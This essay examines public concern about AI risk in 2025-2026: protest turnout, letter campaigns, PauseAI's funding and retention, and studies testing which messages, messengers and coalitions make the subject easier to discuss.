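People without such a circle describe feeling lonely, and losing arguments has little to do with it. The person who asked how to talk to acquaintances about AI gave several public-spirited reasons for wanting them to care, and finally a more personal one: "I get bummed out when nobody knows what I'm talking about." The same person wondered whether it would be honest to claim to be only "mildly concerned", and whether it was wrong to alarm strangers at all.

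People in a group don't have to keep explaining the argument for AI safety to each other, because the other members already know it. PauseAI UK holds social events partly for this reason, and *One year of PauseAI UK* credits them with keeping people active for months and years. This is an organiser's impression, and people who would have stayed anyway may be more likely to attend the events.

This kind of relief can distance people further from those back home. Someone who discusses AI every evening with people who accept the premises gets less practice at talking to people who don't. An old friend who asks how work is going may seem slow to understand, and the friend may feel lectured. The two may then see less of each other without quarrelling or changing their minds.

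Campaigners also have practical worries, such as funding. When PauseAI UK published its review, it had enough money to last only until the end of June 2026. It costs about £100,000 a year to run. The global organisation expected to run out in October. One reader of its appeal for funds asked whether volunteers knew this, since people who put a lot of time into organising a local group would want to know whether it would still have support in six months.

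The number of people who leave is hard to estimate. A high share of MATS alumni work in the field, but that doesn't show how many volunteers and donors stay involved, and there seems to be no published figure for them. PauseAI could not count how many supporters took part in its campaigns until it introduced an email tool in 2026, so it is unlikely to have known how many had stopped.

Surveys of effective altruists offer some indirect signs of strain in the community. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers surveyed it for Rethink Priorities around the end of 2023, about a year after FTX failed, and found that members' satisfaction with the community had declined. In the 2024 EA Survey, 30.6 per cent of respondents said that none of the listed sources, such as conferences and local groups, had led to a new personal connection, up from 19 per cent in 2022. If personal ties keep people involved, this increase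 is a bad sign for the movement. But both surveys reached people who still cared enough to answer, and respondents who made no new connections might already have had many.

An organisation could measure retention fairly easily by recording everyone who came to a first meeting in, say, January, then checking a year later how many had attended anything in the past three months. It would also have to ask those who had stopped why they did. Some would have changed their minds about AI, while others might have had a baby or moved to a town without a group.

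### Concern and action in 2026

Few of the many people who said they were concerned about AI in 2026 took public action. In February about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, in what PauseAI UK called the largest protest ever specifically about AI risks. Its organiser stressed that the count was highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once. Pull the Plug, which helped organise the march, put the number at 500. About half of the marchers had come with that group, which campaigns on the harms AI already causes.

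Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed did not immediately lead to large protests. On 17 September, about two dozen people protested outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, a new organisation called Irreplaceable held walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses. About two dozen people attended the one outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, where some signs were about data centres' water use (KQED, 2026, *Freeze AI Now*).

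November's crowds were bigger. On the 14th, Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities to demand a treaty between the United States and China. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports about 150 people in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. A week later, hundreds marched to Downing Street, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). PauseAI UK had hoped to at least double February's turnout, but "hundreds" is too vague to show whether it did. Chris, a 33-year-old marcher, told a reporter he knew his fears sounded "very crazy and very science fiction", which suggests that even people willing to protest in public may feel they have to apologise for the subject.

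Protest turnout depends on organisers' effort as well as on public worry. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small. Its organiser said that he had been busy and had put much less work into it, and that attendance always tracked the effort put into organising.

Campaigners have gathered many more letters than marchers. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, says in its report on 2025 that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages, about five each. By mid-2026, its count had passed 195,000. Signing a statement is easier still, and *Cheat Sheet*, a guide for campaigners, lists over 136,000 signatures for the Future of Life Institute's letter on superintelligence.

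These numbers look small beside the polls. The 73 per cent of American adults who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival represent roughly 190 million people. Even if all 30,000 of ControlAI's letter-writers were American, they would be about one in 6,000 of that group. Voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely are a fairer comparison. They represent perhaps 45 million people, or 1,500 for each letter-writer. The true ratios are less extreme, because people also write through other organisations or on their own, and because the 30,000 had written before the events of 2026.

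Ready-made emails take little effort to send, so lawmakers may discount them. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about a quarter of the 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list live in Britain, and they have sent over 10,000 emails. The emails alone persuaded an estimated five to ten members of Parliament to sign ControlAI's campaign statement. More than 110 British lawmakers support the campaign, and most of them probably joined because ControlAI's staff briefed them in person. Still, politicians notice when the public doesn't write to them. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support.

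Even fewer people do regular work. PauseAI UK has about 20 volunteers who spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when asked. PauseAI's French branch has more than a hundred paying members. Nobody publishes a total for small donations to AI safety, but PauseAI as a whole ran for three years on less than $600,000 from all sources. That is about a thousandth of what the large funders gave the field in 2025 alone.

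Very few people act on most of the things that worry them, so low numbers of letters and marchers don't prove that AI is a special case. To show that, researchers would need to compare them with the numbers for another issue that causes as much worry. The cause is also young. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November rally in San Francisco, told AFP that people might hear the movement only as a whisper, but that many people whispering together would make a lot of noise (the account appears in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*).

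PauseAI believes it has enough willing people but too few organisers. By the summer of 2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, faster than it could take them in. PauseAI said this while asking for money to hire more staff, but it fits McAdam's findings. Someone who fills in a volunteer form and hears nothing back may end up like the applicants who never went to Mississippi, who were as convinced as those who went but had no one to go with.

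## What has been tried to make AI risk easier to discuss

Advocates have tried to make AI risk easier to talk about by changing what they say, who says it, where people hear it, and which other campaigns they join. Researchers have tested some of these changes, usually by asking people how worried they are straight after they read or hear a message about AI risk. Hardly any researchers have tried to find out whether those people later mention it to a friend, which is harder to measure.

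### Starting with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should begin with concerns such as a child's job prospects, which people who find extinction absurd may still discuss readily. The team thinks warnings of extinction fail for three reasons. People avoid thinking about death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The team inferred this from research on other subjects, and admits it has no direct evidence that this explains how people react to AI.

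In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Fifty-seven per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 per cent worried about their children developing a romantic relationship with an AI. But people ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that most people see AI as one of several things making life less secure, rather than as a separate problem.

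In October 2025 they compared messages directly by asking 1,063 Americans which ones would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the share of times people picked it as least compelling when it was shown from the share of times they picked it as most compelling. If people chose at random, both shares would be 25 per cent and the score would be zero.

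Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method stops people from calling everything important, but some theme has to come last, even if all six would move people to act. So the result doesn't show that warnings of extinction put people off. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can also lower a whole theme's average. Without a line about an AI therapist that scored poorly, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered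 more than the style.

Participants also only reported what they thought would make them act. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their support for government help such as retraining. The theme that scores highest in a message test may therefore produce few letters to lawmakers.

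The authors want public pressure for laws that would reduce catastrophic risk, and their organisation might run a campaign to create it, so they had an interest in finding that the right campaign can work. They had less reason to want extinction to come last, since they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

### Giving people the warning directly

Other tests suggest that people do respond to explicit warnings, at least immediately after reading them. Noah Wilson, who had struggled to convince friends and family that AI catastrophe was more than science fiction, describes a pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*. In it, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. One summarised experts' warnings, and another explained how an AI can take its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult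 to run it. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control to AI. Participants took about three minutes on average to read the text and answer the questions. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81 per cent more supportive of regulation.

Wilson had no comparison group, and asked people whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. The possible answers included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned", so participants may have guessed what he expected. Twenty of them were his friends and family, who may have reported more concern just to be kind. The story about losing control had the largest average effect, but only 25 people read each text, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Wilson considered it definitive that short texts can influence concern,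 but his pilot only makes this plausible.

Hou, Hao and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They randomly assigned participants to read different articles and asked for their views before and after. The analysis included 815 people. Four groups read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used human terms, such as how a model "thinks", and others gave the same facts without them. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

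The human terms made little or no difference to people's views, but the articles about danger changed them substantially. This suggests that advocates gain more from choosing which facts to present than from polishing individual words. But Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, and few people read a shared article that carefully. Participants also answered the second set of questions right after reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

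In *How I'm telling my friends about AI Safety*, a writer who was nervous about sounding crazy shared a draft Facebook post that used jokes to hold friends' attention. The post compared AI to a lightsaber that its owner sets off while unwrapping it, and to a magic monkey's paw that grants wishes too literally. One reader objected that any AI with general intelligence would understand what people meant. The writer replied that such an AI might understand and not care, but thought this distinction wouldn't help a non-technical reader. Leaving it out makes the post easier to enjoy, but also easier for a friend who knows something about AI to rebut.

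### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think warnings of extinction distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Attention on existential risk from AI* sets out the dispute between these critics and people who think both concerns can coexist. If the critics are right, casual conversations about superintelligence make people less worried about problems that lawmakers could fix now.

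*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI threatening human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how much they would matter.

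The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

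Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His experiments support the view that individual readers can worry about extinction and present harms at once, but the critics are also worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research on describing AI in human terms, points out that the experiments don't show how extinction talk affects funding and regulators' attention. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors who sends eight to examine the most powerful models has only two left to investigate biased hiring software.

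### Choosing who delivers the warning

Listeners who can't judge the argument may judge the speaker, but their trust in the speaker doesn't always determine whether they agree. A woman may trust her doctor and still think he is wrong about AI. She may distrust the head of an AI company but agree with his warning, because he seems to have no reason to criticise his own product. If she thinks the warning is a marketing ploy, she may reject it for the same reason she distrusts him.

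The research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI from company heads. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script covered present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then catastrophic risks and possible regulations. In the first round, in July 2026, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

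For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of July's Hugging Face hack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. A danger they might have dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible. Engagious also admitted in the new script that AI risk sounded like a Hollywood film, and participants themselves brought up films such as *2001* and *Terminator*.

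Engagious does not say how many people took part. It also changed several things between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the result. But the result makes sense for people who distrust forecasts, because the hack had already happened and they didn't have to take an executive's word for it.

Distrust of AI companies may also have played a part. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. Wilson's pilot included a text about warnings from experts, whom readers might trust more. It raised concern by 1.52 points on his scale, almost exactly the average for all four texts. The pilot had so few readers that this shows only that the expert text was not obviously more or less effective than an argument or a story.

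The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns on AI policy, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans to test statements from well-known people, with the speakers' names removed (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

| Speaker (hidden from respondents) | What the statement claimed | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
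| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and for a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | America should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

These figures measure agreement with the statements, not trust in the people who made them. Respondents didn't know that the most popular statement came from a pope, so its popularity doesn't show that clergy are the best messengers. It was also easy to agree with, because few people oppose moral discernment and the statement did not mention extinction.

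Researchers could measure the effect of the messenger by showing everyone the same sentence about losing control of AI and attributing it at random to a scientist, a company head, a priest, a politician or nobody. If 50 per cent agreed with the unattributed sentence, 58 per cent with the scientist's and 44 per cent with the company head's, the scientist's name would have raised agreement by eight points and the company head's would have lowered it by six. A separate question about trust would show whether the increase came from people who trust the scientist.

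Some advocates would rather rely on people the listener already knows. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants ordinary people to talk about it in their own communities. Akshyae Singh runs an eight-week programme that helps content creators explain it on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s that found voters were influenced mainly by respected people in their own communities. People also tolerate an odd opinion more readily from a neighbour known for good sense than from a stranger. But nobody appears to have tested whether people find AI risk more convincing when they hear about it from such a neighbour.

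### An evening at Harvard

At a public event about AI risk, nobody has to find the right moment to bring up the subject, because everyone who came expects to hear about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied one such event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing, which might help them understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

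Before and after the event, people used their phones to estimate anonymously how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to 60–80 per cent, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

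Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 61 per cent gave the same answer both times, so a typical member of the audience did not become 20 points more worried. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

When people can only choose among broad ranges, a few of them can move the median a long way. Suppose five people answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 50. If one person moves from 50 to 70, the median rises to 70, even though the other four keep their answers and the mean rises by only four points.

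People who knew little about the subject changed most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or been less able than experts to spot weak ones. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show which explanation is right. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but an hour is a short time to become sure about a question specialists disagree on.

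The audience was not typical of the public, because people chose to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who would never attend such a talk might react quite differently. The analysis also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present. Forty completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average change would look larger than it was.

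The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the event from that of answering the same question twice. People who have just heard an author argue that AI is deadly can also guess which answers he hopes they will give. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The organisers could have created a control group by offering places at random to half the applicants, then asking everyone the same questions. If those not offered places didn't change their answers, the event would be the likely cause of any change among those who went.

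Nobody surveyed the audience again later, either, and people who leave a lecture alarmed can return to their old opinions within days. Asking them a month later whether they had discussed AI risk with anyone who wasn't there would also have been a better test of whether the event had made the subject easier to raise. Soares had an interest in the result because he was both the speaker and an author of the study, though he and Kestin list most of these limitations themselves.

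### A coalition of people with other grievances

Some advocates want to join forces with people who already have complaints about AI, instead of first asking people to worry about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for this approach. It describes a rally in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and most of them men. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about computer chips that would puzzle many passers-by.

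The article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. His teenager is always on ChatGPT, and his older daughter wants to leave college to work in construction. Any of them could want tighter rules for AI companies without having a view on superintelligence. Families like this are probably common. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Among those with jobs, 41 per cent worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

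Alex McCoy, who works for the campaign group Humans First, argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone. He says it needs allies with their own power, such as workers and voters. A network of political committees funded by investors and AI executives claims to have raised $140 million.

Trippenbach and colleagues think such a coalition could also reduce catastrophic risk. They compare it to environmentalism, which brought together people worried about air quality, wildlife and energy. A parent angry about chatbots may demand that companies test their products before release, let independent auditors in, and pay for the harm they cause. The same laws could later apply to systems that might escape human control. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

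The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement because he fears that a campaign that tries to address everyone's complaints will drop extinction, the concern that AI safety advocates care about most. The demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks the field's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

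The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language.

Leicht's main worry is that a milder message wins people for a different cause, and the same worry applies to laws. Compulsory safety tests could help both a worried parent and someone who fears extinction. A ban on one data centre helps its neighbours, but the company can build it in the next county and train the same AI there. The coalition could also split over a complete halt to AI development, the measure that matters most to some of its members. If a halt caused a recession, people who had joined to protect their jobs might want it to end, while those who feared extinction wanted it to continue.

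Defenders of a broad coalition reply that people can join over one concern and learn about others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that fears about AI usually add to each other, and cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. But the published results of those experiments mainly concern whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Leicht's objection is about the reverse, whether someone who joins because of a present harm will come to care about extinction.

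In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, participants heard about jobs, data centres and children before they heard about catastrophe, and the conservatives still weren't convinced by the part about catastrophe. Conservatives took it more seriously only in the second round, when the script added a real incident. So people may be able to move from familiar concerns to catastrophe, but advocates probably have to give them a separate reason to do so.

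The objection matters less if people will support the right laws without fearing extinction. In Engagious' first round, participants backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that support for overseeing AI ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, depending on how the question described the oversight, and that 84 per cent of likely voters agreed that Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed. The 84 per cent figure may be too high because it comes from an agree-or-disagree question. Even so, a coalition could openly ask for laws to prevent the loss of control of AI, instead of trying to add them quietly to a bill about chatbots.

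A coalition would still need members who care enough about those laws to reject a weaker deal. Otherwise its leaders could lose sight of their original purpose, as one critic feared was happening to effective altruists who went into policy. Being frank from the start may help. An organiser who tells a meeting about data centres that she is also worried about extinction will lose some listeners, but those who stay won't feel tricked when the subject comes up later.

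A campaign group could test Leicht's dilution objection by advertising the same meetings in two ways, one mentioning jobs and the other extinction. A year later, it could ask both sets of recruits which laws they would give up in a compromise. The jobs advertisement might well bring in more people. The objection would look strong if hardly any of them had come to care about losing control of AI, and weak if they gave much the same answers as those who came because of extinction.
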